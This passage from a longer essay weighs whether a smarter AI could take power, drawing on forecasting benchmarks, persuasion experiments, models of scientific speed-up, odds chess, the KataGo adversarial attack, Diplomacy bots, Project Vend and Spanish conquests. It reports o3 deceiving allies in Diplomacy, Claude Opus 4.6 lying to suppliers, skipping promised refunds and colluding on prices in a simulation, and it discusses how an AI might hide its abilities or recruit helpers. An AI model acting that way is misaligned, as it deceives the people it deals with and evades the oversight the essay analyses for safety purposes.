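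A more capable general model doesn't always forecast better. In its spring analysis, Metaculus gave 65 bots the same prompt and compared the models behind them. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 11.3, while the newer GPT-5.2 scored 8.6 and the much older o3 scored 8.5, all with wide and overlapping margins of error. For the first time, none of these simple bots reached the top ten of the full tournament. The winners used elaborate procedures to gather news and combine several models' answers. Much of the recent progress may therefore come from better research methods, which people can also use.

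### Beating the market

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, whose prices or crowd forecasts give a probability for each event. Forecasters can see that probability as it stood ten days before their own forecasts are due, so they can score well without any insight of their own. Epoch AI explains that on the benchmark's scale, 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess. The pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that copying the probability would score 70.9. ForecastBench's own test models scored 51.5 without seeing the probability and 68.1 with it, so even with it they did worse than if they had copied it.

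Dominus compared 527 entries with the market and found that 442 did significantly worse. After allowing for the number of comparisons, no entry was demonstrably better. Cassi's system (76.6) and the superforecasters (75.6) came closest. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) finds that the information leading models add to the price stayed near zero from 2024 to 2026 and did not grow with scale. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much, though only one round of human forecasts was available.

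*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) gives some evidence on the other side. Alexander met the founder of a forecasting company who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the betting exchange Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believes him. But people whose AIs lost money are less likely to report it, and a strategy that multiplies a tiny stake in small markets may not work with large sums.

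Markets leave some information unused. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for its forecasters on 16 races, against 0.101 for the betting market Polymarket (lower is better). Those figures assume that the Democrat won Alaska, and the gap would be wider if she lost. Good Judgment sells such forecasts, and the races are not independent tests, because an error in the national polls affects them all. Still, if people can beat the market, an AI that used all the available information might do better than both, but nobody knows by how much.

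AI can also make good forecasts available on many more questions. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while an AI of similar quality can answer almost anything on demand. With such an AI, a government that could previously afford good forecasts on ten questions could get them on ten thousand. This would increase the government's power even if the AI never outperformed the best people on any single question.

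### The questions a conqueror would ask

An AI planning to take control would care more about conditional forecasts, such as what would happen if it leaked a certain document, than about ordinary ones, such as who will win an election. Alexander says that about a year before his article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he consulted thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions but expected it to improve gradually.

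Even a good conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Suppose an opposition party tends to win when the economy is already bad. A forecaster could then correctly predict that the economy will be weak if the opposition wins, even though the victory wouldn't be the cause. To choose an action, the planner needs to know what the action itself would change. Researchers can't rerun an election to find out, so the institute is using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game about building civilisations. They can load a saved game, change one thing, play it forward many times and check whether an AI predicted the effect.

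Forecasters have also done badly at predicting progress in AI itself. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 top forecasters, both human and AI, gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year. AI had solved one by November. That miss alone could be chance, but Alexander says that forecasters have underestimated AI every year. Anyone seeking decisive power would need to predict how soon rivals will catch up, which depends on this same progress.

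### Why better measurement buys little time

Chaos theory puts a firmer limit on some forecasts. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose that a forecaster measures today's temperature to within 0.01 degrees, that the error doubles every day and that the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches 5 degrees. The starting error has to grow 500-fold, which takes about nine doublings, so the forecast is good for nine days. In general, if *e* is the starting error, *L* the largest tolerable error and *T* the doubling time, the forecast lasts for

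*T* × log₂(*L* ÷ *e*).

If a superintelligence built instruments a thousand times as accurate, the forecast would last ten days longer, or nineteen in all, because an error that doubles daily grows 1,024-fold in ten days. Instruments a million times as accurate would extend it to only twenty-nine days. Better reasoning can remove mistakes in the calculation, but it can't supply precision that the measurements lack, and quantum physics limits how precisely anyone can measure.

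Weather forecasts more than about ten days ahead are less accurate than historical averages. Averages often remain predictable in chaotic systems, but in some systems they also drift unpredictably. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can be chaotic, but nobody has shown how unpredictable this makes a person's decisions, let alone a government's. The argument from chaos proves that some things are impossible for any intelligence to foresee, but it doesn't prove that politics is one of them.

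An agent doesn't have to foresee much if it can act. A skilled pinball player can't predict where the ball will be after twenty bounces, but keeps sending it where the flippers can reach it. A farmer who can't predict rain can build a reservoir. Barak and Edelman's point that foresight fails over long periods is therefore a strong objection only to plans that depend on a chain of exact predictions.

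Chaos can even help an agent that measures a system often enough. Small pushes have large effects in a chaotic system, so the agent could steer it with very little force. It would have to keep correcting, because it would lose control as fast as its forecasts lose accuracy. Other agents would also be pushing the system. An opponent that reacts quickly can cancel a push without understanding the plan behind it, and nobody can outguess one that decides by tossing a coin.

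Steering also changes what extra intelligence is worth, because most robust plans, such as building a reservoir, are simple enough for ordinary people to think of. An AI that relied on such plans would benefit mainly from reacting faster and watching more things at once.

### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion covers only persuading people to act against their own interest. They complain that most tests measure something easier. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which they discuss in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, researchers asked some participants whether they believed a claim after talking to a model. These participants lost nothing by changing their minds. Others had to decide whether to give a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do anyway. Neither result shows whether an AI could talk an engineer into sabotaging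 a power station.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports the largest experiments on political persuasion, in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. Models trained with ten times as much computing power moved opinions by about 1.6 points more on a 100-point scale. If that trend continued, a thousandfold increase would add about five points. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51 per cent, and a good prompt by up to 27 per cent. The models persuaded mostly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

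The small effect of scale is the important finding for returns to intelligence. It suggests that a developer with a much bigger model would gain less persuasive power than one that worked hard to make a modest model persuasive. But the models tested covered a limited range, and training compute is only a rough proxy for intelligence. A superintelligence might also find methods of persuasion that this trend doesn't predict.

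*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Participants earned money for correct quiz answers while either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk them into a particular answer. The human persuaders earned a bonus for succeeding. Claude succeeded more often than the human persuaders, including when it argued for a wrong answer, and the participants it misled earned less as a result.

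That counts against the prediction, but not decisively. The human persuaders had a reason to try hard, but they were ordinary participants, and the prediction is about trained persuaders. The stakes were also small, and a quiz player who doesn't know the answer has little reason to resist. Narayanan and Kapoor could also say that someone who accepts a false answer has been fooled about their interest, not persuaded to act against it. That would make the prediction easier to defend but less reassuring, since fooling people would serve an AI just as well.

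An AI could also recruit people by serving their interests. In Bostrom's scenario, the accomplice who mixes the vials may be paid, and in Karnofsky's, the AI's human allies get money or promises. So even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about persuasion, an AI with money could still find helpers.

In persuasion, the number of conversations may matter more than skill. If an AI could win over one person in a thousand, a million conversations would bring it a thousand helpers, though some of the other 999,000 people would tell someone about the attempt. Requiring two people to approve an action greatly reduces this advantage. If each official independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving in, both would do so only one time in a million.

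### Mathematics and the laboratory

Extra intelligence has brought the clearest gains in mathematics. In June 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported that the best model had solved six or seven of ten research-level problems in a test called First Proof. Five months later, a mathematician at Anthropic who had been working with Claude posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *The Wire* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) reports that the proof extends to a more general version of the hypothesis, and that on the same day someone announced a proof of that version made without AI.

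If people were about to prove the generalised hypothesis anyway, AI did not put mathematics decades ahead on that problem. But it did reach the front of a field that the best mathematicians had worked on for more than 150 years. De Neufville used to doubt that language models could produce insights near the edge of human knowledge. He no longer does, and he gives AI's success with open problems as one reason he changed his mind about forecasting.

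In fields like chemistry, AI that makes it easier to have ideas may only lengthen the queue of ideas to test. A chemist with an idea for a catalyst has to make it to find out whether it works, while a mathematician can check a proof by reading it, and a computer can often check it faster.

A backlog of untested ideas can be useful, because a laboratory with fifty promising ideas can test the best five. If AI is good at choosing them, the same number of experiments will yield more. But the experiments still take time, which is why Pinker doubted that faster scientists would speed up science equally. In computer engineering, this limit is called Amdahl's law. If thinking takes 80 per cent of a project's time and experiments take the other 20 per cent, even instantaneous thinking makes the project only five times as fast.

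### A ceiling on the speed of discovery

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, has tried to calculate how much better choices of experiment could help. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, imagines an agent with a pool of hypotheses, of which a share *r* are productive. The agent's intelligence is a number *b* between 0 and 1. With probability *b* it picks the best productive hypothesis, and otherwise it picks one at random, which turns out to be productive with probability *r*. Its chance of making progress with each test is therefore

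*b* + (1 − *b*)*r*.

If every test takes the same time, an agent with skill *b*₁ is faster than one with skill *b*₂ by a factor of

*M* = [*b*₁ + (1 − *b*₁)*r*] ÷ [*b*₂ + (1 − *b*₂)*r*].

Luuk sets *b*₁ at 0.9 for a superintelligence and *b*₂ at 0.1 for an ordinary agent.

| Share of hypotheses that are productive | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| All | 1 |
| 1 in 2 | 1.7 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.8 |
| 1 in 100 | 8.3 |
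| 1 in 1,000 | 8.9 |

Intelligence hardly matters when most ideas work, because anyone can find a good one. It matters more as good ideas become rarer and a random pick becomes almost worthless, but the speed-up never exceeds a factor of nine because the superintelligence has only nine times as much skill.

Luuk tested the formula in 3,000 simulated searches. Each had 100 real hypotheses, and most also had a larger number of dead ends. An agent could test some hypotheses only after confirming others, just as chemists needed to know about atoms before they could study molecules. A test took one unit of time in the digital world and 100 in the physical one. In some runs, ten important hypotheses also needed authorisation, so testing them took 20 times as long in the digital world and five times as long in the physical one. The times below are the average times taken to find everything useful.

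| Scenario | Ordinary agent | Superintelligence | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge in hand, no duds | 22 | 12 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge in hand, many duds | 98 | 13 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with authorisation | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with authorisation | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

Adding duds raised the speed-up from 1.8 to 7.5, but only because the ordinary agent wasted so much time. The superintelligence itself took slightly longer than before. Luuk concludes that the case for a fast takeover requires problems hard enough for intelligence to matter and tests quick enough to give answers soon, which rarely occur together in the physical world. Software has both, and Luuk accepts that events could move very fast there.

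Requiring authorisation made the superintelligence take nearly five times as long in the digital world, but the ordinary agent only 1.6 times as long, because the superintelligence wastes no time and so has nothing else to do while it waits. This is a good argument for requiring authorisation before important actions. But the superintelligence still finished in about a third of the ordinary agent's time. The model also assumes that the superintelligence waits for authorisation, which people worried about a takeover doubt.

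### What the ceiling assumes

The number nine comes from Luuk's choice of 0.1 for the ordinary agent. With a baseline of 0.009, the ceiling is 100, and with 0.0009 it is 1,000. When Luuk ran these cases, the superintelligence was up to 55 and 82 times as fast, respectively. If human scientists find the best available experiment one time in ten, the formula limits any mind to ten times their speed, but the limit is far higher if they find it one time in a thousand. Nobody has measured how often they do, so the formula can state the disagreement clearly but can't settle it.

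A more serious problem is that intelligence in the model is used only to choose among hypotheses already in the pool. It never reduces the resources a test takes, though much of the history of science consists of people doing that. A modern DNA sequencer reads millions of fragments in one run, where earlier machines read a few dozen, so biologists can now ask questions that would once have taken several careers to answer.

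Luuk replies that a new method is itself a hypothesis, which somebody has to build and check at the old speed. But they have to do this only once. Suppose a project needs ten discoveries and each takes a 100-day test, for a total of 1,000 days. An agent that first spent 300 days developing a method ten times as fast could then make all ten discoveries in 100 days, finishing in 400. If the project needed 100 discoveries, the old method would take 10,000 days and the new one 1,300, including development, which is nearly eight times as fast. This gain comes on top of any gain from choosing better hypotheses. Luuk concedes that better instruments could make later tests much faster and that the simulation does not capture this.

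A well-designed experiment can also test many hypotheses at once. Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 chemicals kills a certain bacterium, and that mixing the chemicals doesn't change their effects. Testing them one by one takes about 500 tests on average. Testing a mixture of half of them shows which half contains the right one, and repeatedly halving the remaining candidates finds it in ten tests. Luuk argues that richer experiments add little for an agent that already picks the best hypothesis nine times in ten. But such an agent would hardly need experiments, and for an agent with worse judgement, most of the advantage of extra intelligence could come from designing experiments well.

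Extra intelligence does not remove the wait for equipment and test results. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it in 2012, and better theorizing could not have replaced the collider they needed. Testing directly whether a drug causes harm after five years takes five years. A superintelligence could look for an early sign that predicts the harm, but it would need some long-term cases to check that the sign was reliable.

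Luuk considers the possibility that existing knowledge is already enough for a catastrophe and that only the skill to put it together is missing. In that case, the need for experiments would hardly slow an AI down, and its access to equipment and other people's systems would matter instead. Luuk therefore thinks governments should put more effort into limiting what AIs can access than into limiting how intelligent they are.

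Even a ninefold speed-up would be a huge advantage in a contest, because the AI would do a rival's year of research in about six weeks. But each agent in Luuk's simulations runs one test at a time, and a real rival may have many more laboratories than the AI. If the rest of the world could run a hundred useful experiments for each one the AI ran, being nine times better at choosing experiments would not make up the difference.

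## Whether weaker opponents can defeat a smarter one

Chess players have long made unequal games fair by having the stronger player give "odds", which means starting without a piece. The size of the handicap shows how much missing material a given amount of skill can make up for. Odds games against the best programs therefore give unusually clear evidence of how large a resource disadvantage a superhuman opponent can overcome.

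### Chess without a queen

A blogger, titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, tried this against the program Stockfish 14. On the Elo scale that the international chess federation FIDE uses, titotal rates about 1,100, a master about 2,200 and Stockfish 14 about 3,550. Against an opponent rated *d* points lower, the Elo formula predicts that a player will score, on average,

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

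points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With equal material, titotal could expect to win about one game in 1.3 million.

The chess engine Stockfish lost nine games out of ten when it played without its queen, and won about half when it played without two bishops. When it played without a rook, it beat titotal about twenty times before the first draw, and titotal needed about thirty more games to get a win.

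The amateur avoided blunders and exchanged pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count (a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9), the human starts with 39 points to Stockfish's 30. If all the knights and bishops are exchanged, the count is 27 to 18, and the human's advantage grows from 30 per cent to 50 per cent. The program also has fewer pieces left to set traps with. titotal concluded from this that there is always some imbalance too great for intelligence to overcome, and that people working with a weaker but controllable AI might beat a much smarter rogue one.

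The principle still holds, but the earlier numbers are out of date. Stockfish's search assumes perfect replies, against which a player who is a queen down has no good moves, so it does little to set problems for a fallible human. Volunteers have since built versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, for odds games. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs them on his home computers, and another developer explain the training in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* (Kaufman). A Leela network plays 100,000 to 500,000 games, a piece down, against a network that imitates human players. When it later plays a person, its search assumes that the opponent will keep making human mistakes, and it looks for moves that people tend to miss.

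These versions have beaten some of the best players in the world. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) gives the scores of Benjamin, an American grandmaster, and of Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) covers three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest fast-chess players. The slow games at rook odds are from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), and the games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight are from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Each player has about a minute for the whole game in bullet chess, a few minutes in blitz, and an hour or more in classical chess.

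| Leela plays without | Opponent | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Benjamin | Classical | Leela lost 3.5–4.5 |
| Knight | Caruana | Blitz | Leela won 8.5–0.5 |
| Knight | Nakamura | Blitz | Leela won 14–2 |
| Rook | Club players and masters, average rating 2,166 | Classical | Leela won 22–9 |
| Rook | Nakamura | Blitz | Leela won 9.5–4.5 |
| Queen | Nakamura | Bullet | Drawn match |
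| Queen, for a knight | Grandmasters and international masters | Blitz | Only Jeffery Xiong beat Leela overall, 20–14 |

The Jerusalem event is the best of these tests because the players sat together in a club, which ruled out secret help from a computer, and prize money gave them a reason to try. Leela scored 71 per cent, which is what the Elo formula predicts for a player rated about 2,320 against that field. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that at this slow pace, a player rated about 2,400 would draw a match against Leela at rook odds, and one rated about 2,600 would do so at knight odds.

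With equal pieces, a player rated 2,400 could expect to score roughly one point in 750 games against a program of Stockfish's strength. An extra rook makes the contest even. The same rook helped titotal far less, and he still lost almost every game. Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, says that a knight is worth around a thousand rating points to an international master but perhaps fifty to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway. An advantage in resources is worth most to people who already know how to use it, and governments have had no practice at using theirs against a hostile AI.

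The human's thinking time mattered even more than which piece Leela gave up. Leela moved within a second or two in most of these games, however much time the human had. At rook odds it played like someone rated 2,909 in blitz against top-50 grandmasters, but like someone rated 2,321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. That gap of about 600 points is three times the difference between the ratings needed to hold Leela at knight odds and at rook odds. People gain a lot if they can slow a contest down, provided that the AI doesn't use the extra time as well as they do.

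Even with time to think, the human players had to play very accurately. Stockfish can grade how close a human's moves come to its own, and nobody in Jerusalem won a game with a grade below 97 per cent. Some players lost with grades of 90 to 92 per cent. The losers rarely made obvious blunders, but Leela kept the position so complicated that they eventually overlooked something.

Online results probably make Leela look stronger than it is. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of games at larger handicaps, suggests that people who start winning get bored and stop, while people who keep losing play on. Players may also copy Leela's fast pace and resign too easily. One reader of the analysis, who had played perhaps fifteen ordinary games of chess in their life, played Leela when it had no bishops or knights and won after about nine attempts. They followed titotal's plan of trading pieces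 until Leela has so few possible moves that a beginner can check every one.

A draw is even easier to get. Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, a Colombian player with an online rating of 2,082, posted three blitz games against Leela at rook odds in the discussion of Nakamura's matches. In each he locked the pawns together and moved his king or other pieces back and forth. Leela manoeuvred for as many as 125 moves and never broke through. Because Leela was a rook down, a draw was a good result for it, so these games don't prove that the defence would have held against equal material. They do show a weaker player surviving against a smarter one by keeping the position closed.

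Barak and Edelman point out that real defenders, unlike the Jerusalem players, could have AI help. If the club player could consult Stockfish, the extra rook should decide almost every game, though Kokotajlo doubts that people would have AIs they could trust. Humanity's starting advantage could also be far larger than 39 to 30. A rogue AI that people caught early might face all the world's armies while still depending on humans for electricity, and titotal remarks that it would be hard for an AI to use its intelligence to stop a missile already heading for its servers.

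But a chess player can see from the first move that the other side has no queen. If an AI hid its abilities, as Bostrom expects, people with an advantage over it would not know they were in a contest. As titotal acknowledges, the more intelligent side also benefits from secrets, new inventions and betrayals, none of which exist in chess.

On the other hand, an AI can't practise politics or war the way Leela practised chess, by playing hundreds of thousands of games in which losing did no harm. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, give the example of self-driving cars, whose developers needed more than two decades of trial and improvement because mistakes on the road can do serious harm. An AI can, however, practise small acts of persuasion on millions of users.

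### The blind spot in KataGo

KataGo is one of the strongest programs for the board game Go and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and used that copy's network to predict its replies. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It was otherwise a poor Go player, and human amateurs could beat it.

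The adversary won by building a trap that most people would see. It lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of its stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and loses all the stones in the ring at once. The adversary could still beat KataGo even when KataGo ran ten million steps of search before every move. One of the researchers, a good amateur, learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

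KataGo's developer then added examples of the trap to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained adversary still won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 version, using a new form of the ring. The developer added those positions too. Another adversary then used a larger, more oblong ring to win 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 steps per move. The researchers also tried repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different kind of network, but newly trained adversaries beat those as well. The attacks now succeed less often than the original did, but two rounds of training on the known flaw did not remove it, and people can still handle the shapes easily.

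The KataGo adversary and Leela's odds players won in much the same way. Each modelled the mistakes of its actual opponent, whereas ordinary programs prepare for a perfect one. In the discussion that Kaufman started, a Leela developer suggests adapting the search method used against KataGo to trick humans better. Modelling the opponent let the stronger player in chess win with fewer pieces and the weaker player in Go win with less skill.

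Before an AI is released, its developers have a large advantage in learning what mistakes it makes. They can copy it, put it in the same situation a million times, look inside it and erase its memory of each attempt. Nobody can do any of this to a government. But an AI has read a large share of what people have written about their own weaknesses. If it escaped and went on learning, its developers' old copies would become less and less useful for predicting its mistakes.

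KataGo was also an easy target because it didn't change between games. A person who loses to the ring once will watch for it afterwards, but KataGo kept losing to it. People facing an unfamiliar superintelligence would need to find a flaw without thousands of practice attempts, and the flaw would have to be in a skill its plan depended on. The ring, like the fortresses that Stockfish misjudges, shows that a dominant program can have a blind spot, but it gives little reason to expect that people would find a superintelligence's blind spot in time.

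### Diplomacy, where the others can talk

Chess and Go have two players and no hidden information, whereas the board game *Diplomacy* has seven players, who command the powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private, but their promises are not binding. They then write down their moves and reveal them all at once. Nobody can conquer the board alone early on, so each player needs allies and must guess when those allies will betray them.

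Meta's program Cicero combined a language model, which wrote the messages, with a planning system that predicted what the other players would do. In 2022 it played 40 games against 82 people in an anonymous online league. It ranked in the top tenth of participants who had played more than one game. It averaged 25.8 per cent of the available points, while its opponents averaged 12.4 per cent.

In Diplomacy, seven equal players would each average about 14 per cent of the points. Cicero averaged nearly twice that, yet three-quarters of the points went to other players. A chess player with a comparable advantage would win nearly every game. In a game with several players, the best one gets a larger share but seldom takes everything, partly because the others can combine against whoever is ahead, just as two gunmen in a three-way duel may both aim at the best marksman.

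Cicero's opponents had less chance to do that because, although they knew that the site took part in AI research, nobody told them which games included a program until the study was over. It's hard to say how Cicero would have done if the other six players had known from the start that the seventh was a machine with an excellent record.

Cicero was also better at tactics than at negotiation. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan et al., 2024) reports about two dozen further games between Cicero and people and analyses the messages. Cicero consistently outplayed the humans but had trouble with deception and persuasion. This weakens the use of Cicero as proof that machines can already manipulate people into handing them power. It is also a problem for the sceptics, because Cicero won a game famous for negotiation without being especially good at it.

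Newer language models lie less clumsily. In 2025 Alex Duffy of the media company Every had a range of them play *Diplomacy* against one another. OpenAI's o3 was the most successful, largely because it deceived its allies. In one game it helped persuade Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to join a coalition by promising a four-way draw, which the rules did not allow, and then eliminated it. Claude's greater trust hurt it more than any difference in tactical skill, and it was not obviously the less intelligent of the two. Models have improved a great deal since then. The games also had no human players, so they provide little evidence of how well people would detect the same lies.

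*Diplomacy* resembles politics more closely than chess does, but all seven players know who is playing and what counts as winning. A company that hires an AI adviser may never think of it as a player. The game also ends, so someone who betrays every ally in one league game can join another the next day with a clean reputation, whereas a state or an AI with a public record of treachery carries that record into its later dealings.

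### The shopkeeper that gave things away

Business involves a different kind of resistance, because customers can do damage just by talking a shopkeeper into bad deals. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a version of Claude named Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. In this experiment, called Project Vend, Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by message.

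Claudius could find suppliers, but employees easily talked it into giving them discount codes and free gifts. It offered staff 25 per cent off, although nearly all its customers were staff. When someone pointed this out, it announced an end to discounts, but it was offering them again within days. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, it bought a supply of metal cubes and sold them below cost. Yet when a customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. The shop started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800.

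Anthropic tried again with newer models, better record-keeping and a second AI as chief executive, and reported in December 2025 that the shop had mostly stopped losing money. Its AI still nearly signed a contract for the future delivery of onions, which a 1958 American law forbids, but stopped when an employee mentioned the law. The same month, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that its journalists, who had a machine of their own, had persuaded Claudius to set every price to zero and to buy a PlayStation, supposedly for marketing, which it gave away. After Andon Labs added an AI chief executive to impose discipline, a reporter forged documents in which an imaginary board suspended the chief executive's powers, and the prices went back to zero. The business ended more than $1,000 in the red.

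In these cases people did beat an AI that knew far more facts than any of them, but it's unclear whether they were "weaker". Claude, which ran the shop in 2025, had wide knowledge but poor judgement, and a sensible teenager might have run the shop better. Anthropic also suspected that training Claude to be helpful had made it too ready to grant requests. An AI trying to take power would presumably be less willing to grant them.

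Even a shrewder AI would face some of the same difficulty. Dozens of people could bring Claudius a new story every hour and lose nothing if it failed, and only one story had to work. An AI that secretly recruited helpers would be vulnerable in the same way, because each of them could lie to it, cheat it or betray it. Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence helps much with persuasion, and compare the problem to talking a dog out of a bone. Claudius's experience at the shop suggests that an AI can be endangered as much by what people say to it as by failing to persuade them.

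Models have improved quickly at running businesses in simulation, where the suppliers and customers are also software. Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2 gives a model $500 and a vending machine to run for a simulated year. Some suppliers quote outrageous prices or change the terms after a deal. Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 on average in November 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs had estimated that a good strategy could make around $63,000, far more than either model made, though stronger models have come out since.

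Claude Opus 4.6 earned part of its profit by promising refunds that it never paid and lying to suppliers about what their competitors charged. In a version with several AI-run machines, it arranged with its rivals to keep prices up and steered them towards expensive suppliers. Within a year, the typical failure of AI shopkeepers had changed from gullibility to cheating. But simulated suppliers can't share information with each other or go to court, and a real business that treated people this way would damage its reputation. Its losses would also be permanent, because nobody would replace the assets it had signed away as Anthropic could refill the fridge after a bad week.

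### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

People look to history for evidence about conflicts without agreed rules. Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) argues that small groups have taken over large societies within a few years with only a modest advantage in technology and experience. If so, an AI would not need vastly superior abilities to do the same.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, some horses and a few cannon. The Aztec empire had several million subjects. Cortés took its ruler, Moctezuma, hostage in his own capital, was driven out with heavy losses in 1520, and returned and captured the city in 1521. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he met the Inca ruler Atahualpa at Cajamarca in 1532. Atahualpa's army of tens of thousands was camped nearby, but he entered the town square with attendants who were mostly unarmed. The Spaniards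 seized him, took a huge ransom in gold and silver, and killed him.

Historical evidence supports the sceptics' usual answer, that disease and local allies explain much of the Spaniards' success. Smallpox swept the Aztec capital between Cortés's expulsion and his return, and killed Moctezuma's successor. In the Inca empire, an epidemic, probably also smallpox, killed Atahualpa's father and set off a war of succession that had only just ended when Pizarro arrived. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall treats the story that a handful of Spaniards toppled empires by themselves as a legend. Tens of thousands of Indigenous soldiers, above all from the city-state of Tlaxcala, fought beside Cortés in the final siege.

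Kokotajlo uses his third case to answer the point about disease. Afonso de Albuquerque led Portuguese fleets in the Indian Ocean, where people had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, using little more than a thousand men at Malacca, and Portugal came to dominate much of the region's sea trade. Disease can't explain this success, though better ships and guns can explain much of it.

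But Afonso held only ports and sea lanes, not India as a whole, and the great powers on land were largely content to leave the sea to him. The political scientist J. C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that Europeans of this period had no general military superiority over Asian states, and got as far as they did by deferring to strong rulers and working with local partners. Afonso had help from a Hindu privateer at Goa and from Chinese merchants at Malacca, and he failed to take Calicut and Aden. His career is a better precedent for an AI that gains control of a vital network, such as payments or cloud computing, than for one that rules the world.

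Choosing three famous winners also makes conquest look easier than it was, because it leaves out the expeditions that failed. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico eight years before, marched about 300 men into Florida. They had much the same weapons and ambitions as the successful conquerors. Hunger, disease and the local people destroyed the expedition, and four survivors reached Mexico in 1536.

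The Spaniards were no more intelligent than the people they conquered, but they had knowledge that the other side lacked. Pizarro could draw on Cortés's example of seizing the ruler first, while Atahualpa seems to have known nothing about the fall of the Aztecs eleven years earlier. He walked into the square because he didn't know that a war had started. People today, by contrast, have read many stories about machines that take over, but they might still fail to recognise a real attempt if it looked like a profitable product or a helpful ally.

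Disease is the part of Cortés's conquest that applies least directly to AI. Cortés brought it by accident, whereas an AI would have to make a biological weapon and release it. The alliances are a much closer parallel. Tlaxcala had fought the Spaniards, then joined them to be rid of an old enemy. That was a reasonable choice for Tlaxcala, but it helped Spain conquer Mexico. A company or state that used a dangerous AI against its rivals could reason in the same way.

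Cortés's opponents had a chance to defeat him in July 1520, when he reached Tlaxcala with a few hundred wounded men after the Aztecs had driven him from their capital. Aztec envoys proposed an alliance against the Spaniards, and one of Tlaxcala's war leaders wanted to accept. The council refused because it feared the Aztecs, Tlaxcala's enemies for generations, more than the Spaniards it had met less than a year before.

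## How large a lead one developer or AI could hold

A lead has to last long enough for its holder to use it, and in AI the leaders have rarely stayed ahead for more than a few months. The Spaniards who conquered the Inca had enough time. Within five years of Atahualpa's capture, Inca rebels were fighting them with captured horses and guns, but by then the Spaniards already held the capital.

### Gaps between public models

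The lead in AI capabilities has passed from OpenAI to Anthropic, according to a late-2026 comment by the pseudonymous analyst nostalgebraist on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The comment compares the two companies' records on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and this put OpenAI ahead. Anthropic's models began improving faster by a similar amount in late 2025 and have since taken the lead.

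Developers of open-weight models are further behind, though how far depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, but six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, puts two recent open models four to seven months behind on hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The longer lag in hacking is more relevant here because hacking matters more to a developer or AI trying to seize power than most of what general indexes cover.

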